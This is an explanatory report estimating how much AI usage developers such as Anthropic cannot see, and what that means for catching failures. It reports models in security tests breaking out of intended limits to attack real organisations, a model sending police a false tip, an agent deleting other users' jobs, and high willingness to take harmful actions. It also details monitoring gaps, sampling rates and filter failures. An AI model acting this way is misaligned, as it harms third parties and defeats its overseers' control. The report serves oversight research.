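ΔU = Σ Δwᵢ × uᵢ + Σ wᵢ × Δuᵢ + Σ Δwᵢ × Δuᵢ

The first sum is the mix effect and the second is the rule effect. The third is the cross term, which appears when a channel changes in both size and visibility.

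Suppose a cloud platform grows from 10% to 30% of a developer's usage, while the fraction of the platform's usage that the developer can't see falls from 100% to 80%. The developer sees all its other usage. The unseen share of total usage then rises 14 percentage points, from 10% to 24%. The platform's growth alone would add 20 points (the mix effect), and the fall in the unseen fraction alone would subtract 2 (the rule effect). The remaining −4 points come from the two changes interacting (the cross term).

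The cross term is awkward to interpret, so using the average of the first and last years' values for wᵢ and uᵢ is easier. This splits the cross term equally between the mix effect and the rule effect. In the example, the mix effect becomes +18 points and the rule effect −4, which still add up to 14.

The split also depends on how we define the channels. When customers sign zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, the resulting drop in visibility is a rule effect if all direct sales are one channel, but a mix effect if ZDR sales are a separate channel. The calculations below treat direct sales as one channel.

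### Anthropic's series

Anthropic is the only developer with enough published data for a series covering all four years. The initial middle assumptions in the estimate for early 2026 are that Anthropic can't see 95% of cloud sales and that 17.5% of direct sales are under ZDR. Under these assumptions, Anthropic's broad share is 0.95 times the clouds' share of revenue plus 0.175 times the direct share. The revised assumptions replace 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.175 with 0.144.

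| Period | Clouds' share of revenue (reported) | Broad share, initial assumptions (derived) | Broad share, revised assumptions (derived) | Revenue from unseen usage, initial assumptions (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% | 26% | 22% | $11 million |
| 2024 | 32% | 42% | 35% | $163 million |
| 2025 | 47% | 54% | 45% | $2.5 billion |
| First half of 2026 | 48% | 55% | 46% | $8.9 billion |

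Under the initial assumptions, each percentage point of revenue that moves from direct sales to the clouds raises the broad share by 0.775 points. The clouds gained 37 points between 2023 and early 2026, so the broad share rose by 29. The whole increase comes from this shift in revenue, but only because the calculation holds the unseen fraction of each channel constant.

ZDR contracts may well have become more common. If they covered 5% of direct sales in 2023 and 17.5% in 2026, the 2023 share would have been 15% instead of 26%. The share would then have risen 40 points, with 31 from the mix effect and 9 from the rule effect.

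The 2023 figure could also be too low. If subscriptions were negligible that year, all direct sales were metered. If a quarter of those sales were under ZDR, the 2023 share would be 33%, the mix effect would be +27 points, and the rule effect would be −5. In both cases, the move to clouds explains most of the rise.

The rise from 54% in 2025 to 55% in 2026 is too small to mean much. The 2026 figure includes sales through Microsoft, which Anthropic can usually monitor. If those sales were 3% of revenue, excluding them would lower the broad share to about 52%, slightly below the 2025 figure.

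The amount of unseen usage kept growing anyway. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice its total for 2025. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi. If the broad share was still 55%, customers spent about $9.2 billion that quarter on usage Anthropic couldn't re-examine, more than they spent on such usage in the first half of the year.

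### The market in 2023 and 2024

In 2023, most people used AI through a developer's own app or API, and ChatGPT was by far the best-known app. But the main channels that developers don't see already existed. Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models through its cloud, and Amazon opened Bedrock to all customers in September. Meta released the weights of its Llama model to researchers in February, then released Llama 2 in July under a licence that let most companies use it commercially.

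Both routes spread in 2024. Cloud providers sold newer versions of Llama alongside closed models, and the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through them nearly tripled. But Anthropic had only $386 million in revenue, so its figures are a poor guide to the whole market.

There is too little evidence to estimate the market-wide share for 2023 and 2024. No token counts are available for hosts or ChatGPT in those years, and total usage was so small that a few missing companies could change the answer. Google processed about 0.3 trillion tokens a day in May 2024, and China about 0.1 trillion earlier that year. A host processing 50 billion tokens a day would have equalled an eighth of their combined volume. By mid-2026, the same host would have accounted for less than 0.01% of the world's tokens.

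### DeepSeek and the Chinese models in 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The release drew worldwide attention to Chinese open-weight models, but people who used DeepSeek's own app or API did not add to the unseen share.

The token counts for late 2025 are better, but they still allow a very wide range of estimates. Google, OpenAI's API and China together processed about 152 trillion tokens a day. ByteDance accounted for roughly 60 trillion of China's 100 trillion. A low estimate of the strict share is about 3%, assuming that 5% of the other 40 trillion ran outside the developers' servers and that the only hosted usage elsewhere was the 2 trillion a day that Together AI reported.

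The high estimate of the strict share is 22%. It uses 40% instead of 5% and assumes that other hosts, clouds and companies' own servers handled another 20 trillion. Including ChatGPT in the total would lower both figures.

Our estimate for 2025 ranges from 3% to 22%, which is too wide to give a useful figure or to tell how much the share had changed by mid-2026. We can't infer the change from the hosts' growth either, because the rest of the market was also growing quickly. Volume at Fireworks, one of the hosts, rose about 2.7-fold between its last two funding rounds, while Google's rose 2.5-fold between October 2025 and May 2026.

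### Agents in 2026

Agents use far more tokens than people chatting, and they mostly reach models through APIs. Suppose 19% of the tokens on OpenAI's API are under ZDR, as the earlier middle assumptions imply. If agents raised the API from 10% to 22% of OpenAI's tokens, the company's broad share would rise by about two points even if no one signed a new contract.

Agents also give programmers a reason to look for cheap tokens. On Vercel's routing service, DeepSeek passed Google in July 2026 as the second-largest developer by tokens, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Anthropic was first, with 30% of tokens and 65.1% of spending, so a series that tracks spending would miss much of the move to cheaper models.

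The change looks much smaller when we count customers. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* found that in July only 6.1% of businesses using AI paid for platforms that serve open-weight models, up 0.2 points from June. First-time buyers still chose American developers, while the heaviest spenders were using more open-weight models. This pattern would raise the unseen share of tokens well before it changed what most companies use.

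The worldwide share probably rose between 2023 and 2026, since both cloud resale and open-weight hosting grew from very little. But the rise may have been modest, because usage of Google's own products, which Google can monitor, grew from at most 0.3 trillion tokens a day in May 2024 to about 80 trillion in May 2026.

### Longer storage in 2025

Two changes in 2025 made developers keep more text, but neither had much effect on the unseen share.

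The first was a court order on 13 May in The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI. The judge told the company to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats and API responses that OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days, according to *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* (Willison, 2025).

The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to ordinary API customers. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), it didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API traffic under ZDR. Nearly everything the order covered was therefore already at level D, and ZDR traffic stayed at level B.

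OpenAI's safety staff couldn't freely use the archive either, because the company kept the preserved text in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. If OpenAI had discovered a new kind of misuse in August, its investigators couldn't have searched the deleted chats from May for earlier cases.

The order may even have raised the broad share slightly, because it gave API customers another reason to ask for ZDR. There is no evidence of how many did.

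OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September under an agreement the court approved on 9 October, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. OpenAI still holds some user data from April to September 2025. It must also keep data from ChatGPT accounts that the newspaper has flagged, according to Willison (2025), *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*.

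The second change came in August 2025, when Anthropic announced that it would train models on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they opted out, and would keep the data of those who didn't for up to five years. Field reports in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that users had until 28 September to choose.

The longer retention period didn't change the unseen share, because consumer chats were already at level D, but it does let a developer search more past conversations when it learns of a new failure. A developer that stores text for 30 days can search only about 8% of the past year's conversations, if its traffic has been steady, while one that stores text for five years can search all of them.

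### The June 2026 storage rule

Anthropic requires that it or a cloud provider store all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and this rule seems to have a much larger effect on the share. Suppose Fable accounted for 11% of Anthropic's usage, drew evenly from all customers and became fully visible to Anthropic. The broad share would then fall from 55% to 49%, since 11% of 55% is about six points.

The rule's true effect was probably less than one point, mainly because most of Anthropic's unseen usage runs on clouds. Anthropic says that text stored under the rule by Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud stays with that cloud, so this usage remained at level A. Clouds account for about 46 of the 55 points and direct ZDR contracts for only 9, so the rule could lower the broad share by at most 11% of 9, or about one point.

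The 11% is also too high as a share of all usage because it measures spending. In the same Ramp data, Fable made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Ramp drew these figures from customers of its token-management product, who are disproportionately technology companies, and Ramp Economics Lab expects Fable's true adoption to be even lower. Ramp's wider customer base is weighted towards smaller firms, according to IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026).

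Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, includes another breakdown of Ramp's July data, in which Fable has 8.0% of spending on Anthropic. The ten models listed add up to only 63%. The tenth has 0.7%, so lower-ranked models could hardly account for the missing 37%. Most of it is probably spending that Ramp couldn't match to a model, such as subscriptions. If so, 8% is the better figure for Fable's share of all business spending on Anthropic.

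Finally, some customers were more likely to use Fable than others. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses with ZDR contracts refused to use it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic at first included Fable in its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. This would have increased use among people whose chats Anthropic could already see.

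The table adds these corrections one at a time.

| Assumptions | Fall in Anthropic's broad share |
|---|---|
| Fable is 11% of usage, drawn evenly, and all of it becomes visible | 6.0 points |
| The same, but text stored by Amazon and Google stays with them | 1.0 point |
| The same, but Fable is 8% of usage | 0.7 points |
| The same, but ZDR customers use Fable half as much as the average customer | 0.4 points |

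The broad share could have fallen further if customers turned on storage in workspaces where they also used older models. If a tenth of direct ZDR usage was in such workspaces, the broad share would be another 0.9 points lower. But customers who cared enough to negotiate ZDR had good reason to keep Fable in a separate workspace.

The rule barely changed the figure for the first half of 2026. According to *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026), Anthropic withdrew Fable on the evening of 12 June, three days after its release, and restored it on 1 July. The rule therefore applied to Fable traffic for less than four of the 181 days, so even the full six-point effect would have lowered the half-year average by only about 0.1 points.

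### What the September arrangement reversed

Direct customers who accepted Anthropic's temporary ZDR exemption for Fable in September returned to level B, so the rule no longer lowered the broad share for them.

The reversal was partial, because Anthropic still stores other customers' Fable traffic by default. It added Fable 5.2 to this rule in November. If the exemption covered three quarters of the affected usage, a 0.7-point fall in the share would shrink to about 0.2 points.

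A bank that had refused Fable in June could also start using it in September without changing the unseen share, because its requests to Opus had been at level B under ZDR and its requests to Fable would be at level B too.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's system for monitoring customer-held data, could have a larger effect than the June rule because Anthropic plans to offer it on Bedrock and Google Cloud as well as on its own platform. About 3.6 points of Anthropic's broad share would move from level A to level C if Fable made up 8% of cloud usage, all of that usage moved to the new system, and Anthropic received alerts from the clouds.

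## From unseen traffic to undetected failures

A developer that can't see 55% of its traffic may miss a larger or smaller share of the failures. A failure here means misuse that gets past a model's safeguards or harmful behaviour that nobody asked the model for. Failures may be more or less common in unseen traffic than elsewhere, and a developer can also miss them in traffic that it stores but never examines.

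### Converting a share of traffic into a share of failures

If S is the unseen share of traffic, rᵤ is the failure rate in unseen traffic and rᵥ is the failure rate in seen traffic, then:

unseen fraction of failures = S × rᵤ / (S × rᵤ + (1 − S) × rᵥ)

If S is 0.55, which was Anthropic's broad share under the initial assumptions, then 550,000 of every million requests are unseen and 450,000 are seen. At a rate of 10 failures per million requests, the seen traffic produces 4.5 failures. If unseen traffic fails twice as often, it produces 11 failures, or 71% of the total. If it fails half as often, it produces 2.75, or 38%.

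| Unseen share of traffic | Unseen fails half as often | Equally often | Twice as often | Five times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (worldwide, strict) | 11% | 20% | 33% | 56% |
| 26% (worldwide, broad) | 15% | 26% | 41% | 64% |
| 46% (Anthropic, revised) | 30% | 46% | 63% | 81% |
| 55% (Anthropic, initial) | 38% | 55% | 71% | 86% |

For Anthropic, the estimated share of failures that occur in unseen traffic is 33 percentage points higher if unseen traffic fails twice as often as monitored traffic than if it fails half as often. The likely range for Anthropic's unseen share of traffic, broadly defined, is 35% to 58%, a spread of 23 points, so the failure rates matter at least as much as the size of the unseen share.

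Both rates and S have to be in the same unit. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found Claude Mythos Preview getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or single responses. A long coding session might contain 200 responses. At 0.01% per response, about 2% of such sessions would include a failure.

### Which traffic fails more often

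Developers can't measure the failure rate in traffic they don't see, and no cloud provider or host is known to have published one. We therefore have to estimate the ratio from what we know about the users, their tasks and the models they choose.

Agents are the main reason to expect more failures in Anthropic's unseen traffic, because people who aren't following an agent's work can't correct a mistake halfway through. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) rated from 1 to 5 how much each user left to Claude's judgment. Sessions in Claude Code, its coding tool, scored 0.37 points higher than chats and office tasks. About two thirds of the difference came from people leaving more to Claude on the same kinds of work. When Claude wrote a blog post in chat, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude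 Code session had a single human prompt.

Those Claude Code sessions were visible to Anthropic, so they don't measure unseen traffic directly. But customers who buy Claude through clouds or under zero-retention contracts are mostly businesses connecting it to their own software, and much of that work probably runs unsupervised too. An insurer that summarises thousands of claims a day, though, has usually tested Claude on the task and has staff who handle the results.

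Deliberate misuse varies more by channel. Someone who expects a developer to close their account has a reason to run an open-weight model instead. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a surveillance system that also ran on local models, so banning its operators' account did not affect it. ZDR customers must identify themselves and get approval. Misuse is therefore probably more common than average on privately run open-weight models and less common under ZDR.

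Harm from conversation probably follows the opposite pattern, at least for Anthropic. *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* reports that the company's classifiers rated about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in roughly 1 in 1,300, though the ratings measure potential rather than confirmed harm. Most such conversations take place in Anthropic's own app, where the company can see them. The pattern is less clear worldwide, since role-play made up about half of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in 2025.

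The choice of model could affect a channel's failure rate as much as any of these factors. In a simulated security exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Anthropic (2026) found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A channel's failure rate could therefore change when its customers upgrade to a new model, even if they keep doing the same work.

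A single ratio for all failures would hide these differences. "Twice as often" is a reasonable assumption for mistakes by agents at Anthropic, and even "half as often" may be too high for harmful conversations, but neither figure is a measurement.

### What published usage studies leave out

Studies of AI use don't supply the missing rate, because they sample traffic that developers already see. OpenAI's 2025 study of consumer ChatGPT use left out business and education plans, the API, and people who had opted out of having their chats used for training.

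Anthropic's Economic Index covers more channels. Its March 2026 edition sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API, dated 5 to 12 February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Most of the API data comes from businesses, as Anthropic (2026) noted in January. The June edition replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling, but its API data still includes only traffic sent directly to Anthropic. It excludes Claude use on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and presumably ZDR traffic.

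Anthropic has also let outsiders study its data. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. The conversations all came from the Free, Pro and Max plans, and METR's coding sessions came only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

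The researchers never saw the conversations. Claude answered a fixed set of questions about each one and grouped similar answers, and the system dropped any group with too few conversations or accounts. This protects privacy, but a failure that happened only once or twice could be in the sample and missing from the results. Anthropic warns that the method can also overstate how often things go wrong. If a question makes Claude name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small.

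### Stored traffic that nobody examines

Four break-ins during Anthropic's own security tests show how long a failure can go unnoticed in stored transcripts. According to the test instructions, the Claude models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected, and they attacked real organisations' systems. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

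Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, the earliest from April. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to investigate, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

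The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents but no others that were as serious. Anthropic had access to the January transcript for about seven months before anyone noticed what was in it.

A short retention window would make late discoveries of failures impossible. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that on 18 July Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and that Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. If this had happened in customer traffic with 30-day storage, the text would have been gone for six weeks by then.

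rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic samples 100% of one kind of traffic from its employees' use of Claude, but only 25%, 5%, and 0.2% or less of other kinds. People read about 50 cases a week. According to rud.is, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. A company looks hardest where it expects trouble, so this kind of sampling is least likely to catch failures that nobody expected.

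Some internal use left no record. In one case, an agent working for an employee whose usage wasn't logged deleted a large number of other jobs on a computing cluster, and people found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a transcript.

### The contractor-traffic gap

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a larger gap in its monitoring of traffic it had stored. The company hires contractors through vendors to chat with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people produced around 133 million of these exchanges, and none went through the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking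 and the recording of flags, so no alerts reached a reviewer.

Once Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. Sonnet marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous answers so that the company can fix the weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

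This traffic was at level D, and the later review was possible only because Anthropic had stored the text. If the contractors had been working under zero retention, the company would have learned in April that its filters had been off for eleven months, but could not have found out what it had missed. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other, similar problems it doesn't know about.

### From a failure to a detection

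A developer catches a failure only if it can see the traffic, examines it and recognises the problem:

share of failures caught = seen share × examined share × detection rate

Each factor should be a share of failures, not of traffic. Suppose a developer with an S of 0.55 has 1,000 failures in a month, and failures are twice as common in unseen traffic as in seen traffic.

1. About 290 of the failures are in traffic the developer can see.
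2. The developer's software examines a random 10% of that traffic, which contains 29 of them.
3. The software recognises half of those, so the developer catches about 15.

That is 1.5% of all failures. The 10% and the 50% are assumptions. The example counts only failures the developer can study later, so it leaves out any that a classifier blocks in real time in ZDR traffic.

In this example, gaining access to all the unseen traffic and sampling it at the same rate would raise the number caught from 15 to 50. Examining everything already in storage would raise it to 145. A developer that reads little of what it stores can therefore catch more by examining more of it than by changing its contracts, though this would take ten times as much checking.

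A developer can also catch more failures by choosing which traffic to examine. If software picked out the riskiest-looking 10% of traffic, and that 10% contained half of the visible failures, the developer would catch about 73 failures.

The detection rate is hard to measure because doing so requires a set of known failures. Anthropic tested several monitors on its three main break-ins. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, while the classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three. Two out of three is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 99%. It also probably overstates the rate, since a test on known incidents leaves out any that were too hard to find. Further filtering can lower the rate. In Anthropic's internal monitoring, a second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk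 Report*, points out that in two cases it also discards most of the real problems.

For the same reason, the number of failures a developer catches is a poor guide to the number that occur. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, and 84% of them came from matching files already known. Known files are the easiest to detect, so they probably make up a larger share of the reports than of the abuse. A rise in reports could come from more abuse or better detection.

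### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a developer examines n randomly chosen sessions and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that all n sessions are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) With 250,000 clean sessions, the failure rate is probably below 12 per million. If the check detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 24 per million.

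The rule is also useful for small samples. If the 30 red-teaming transcripts that Anthropic's staff read were a random selection from the 378 that Sonnet had flagged, finding no misuse in them gives an upper limit of about 10% on the share of flagged transcripts that involved real misuse. As many as 38 of the 378 could have involved misuse without making it surprising that the staff found none.

The limit applies only to the traffic that the sample came from. Anthropic's break-ins show how much this matters, even though it did find failures there. One of the three incidents in the first scan involved four runs of the same test, so there were six bad runs in 141,000 transcripts, or about 1 in 23,500. The wider search had seven bad runs in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. Both rates are correct, but the second set includes a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work. (The repeated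 runs also break the rule's assumption that sessions are independent.)

Unseen traffic is a more extreme case, because none of it could have been in the sample. A sample of 250,000 sessions with no failures would limit the failure rate in seen traffic to 12 per million, but it would put no limit on the rate in Claude sessions on Bedrock. A sample of a billion such sessions would lower the limit for seen traffic to 3 per billion, and the rate on Bedrock would still be unknown.

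An overall limit therefore requires an assumption about how often unseen traffic fails. If unseen traffic fails at most five times as often as seen traffic, and S is 0.55, the overall rate is at most (0.55 × 5 + 0.45) × 12, or about 38 per million. The 250,000 sessions provide no evidence for the factor of five.

### How developers hear about failures they can't see

Tests by outsiders are probably the best substitute for the missing traffic. A flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy of the model, so a tester can find it without seeing customers' requests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet, according to rud.is. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that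 the Institute hadn't told the models to stay off the internet.

Ten out of 122 is 8%, but that isn't an estimate for ordinary customers, because the models ran with safeguards removed. Anthropic also says security tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles. A developer can use such tests to learn that a kind of failure exists, but not to estimate how often it happens on someone else's cloud.

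Customers and victims can only report failures they notice, and they often miss them. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations in Anthropic's first three break-ins had detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them, even though one was a security company. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own system and had filed it as spam.

Outside tips have worked better in some cases. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to contractors who were using a stolen key to reach models outside their assigned work. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. The company also pays people who report ways around its safeguards and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of such workarounds.

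Criminals who use several channels can reveal themselves in the one the developer sees. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who used a stolen key to Claude for about three weeks, attacking other organisations and working on a shop for stolen payment cards. Investigating such a case can uncover tools and victims beyond the developer's own traffic. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases to publish and says they aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate a rate.

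Public incident databases add less than their size suggests, because they include only failures that someone has already noticed. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes break-ins that Anthropic itself had announced, so treating the entry as further evidence would count the same discovery twice.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that since October 2026, the US government has required AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. This should help victims learn what a developer has found. It is less clear whether a cloud provider or host that finds a failure in someone else's model must tell the developer.
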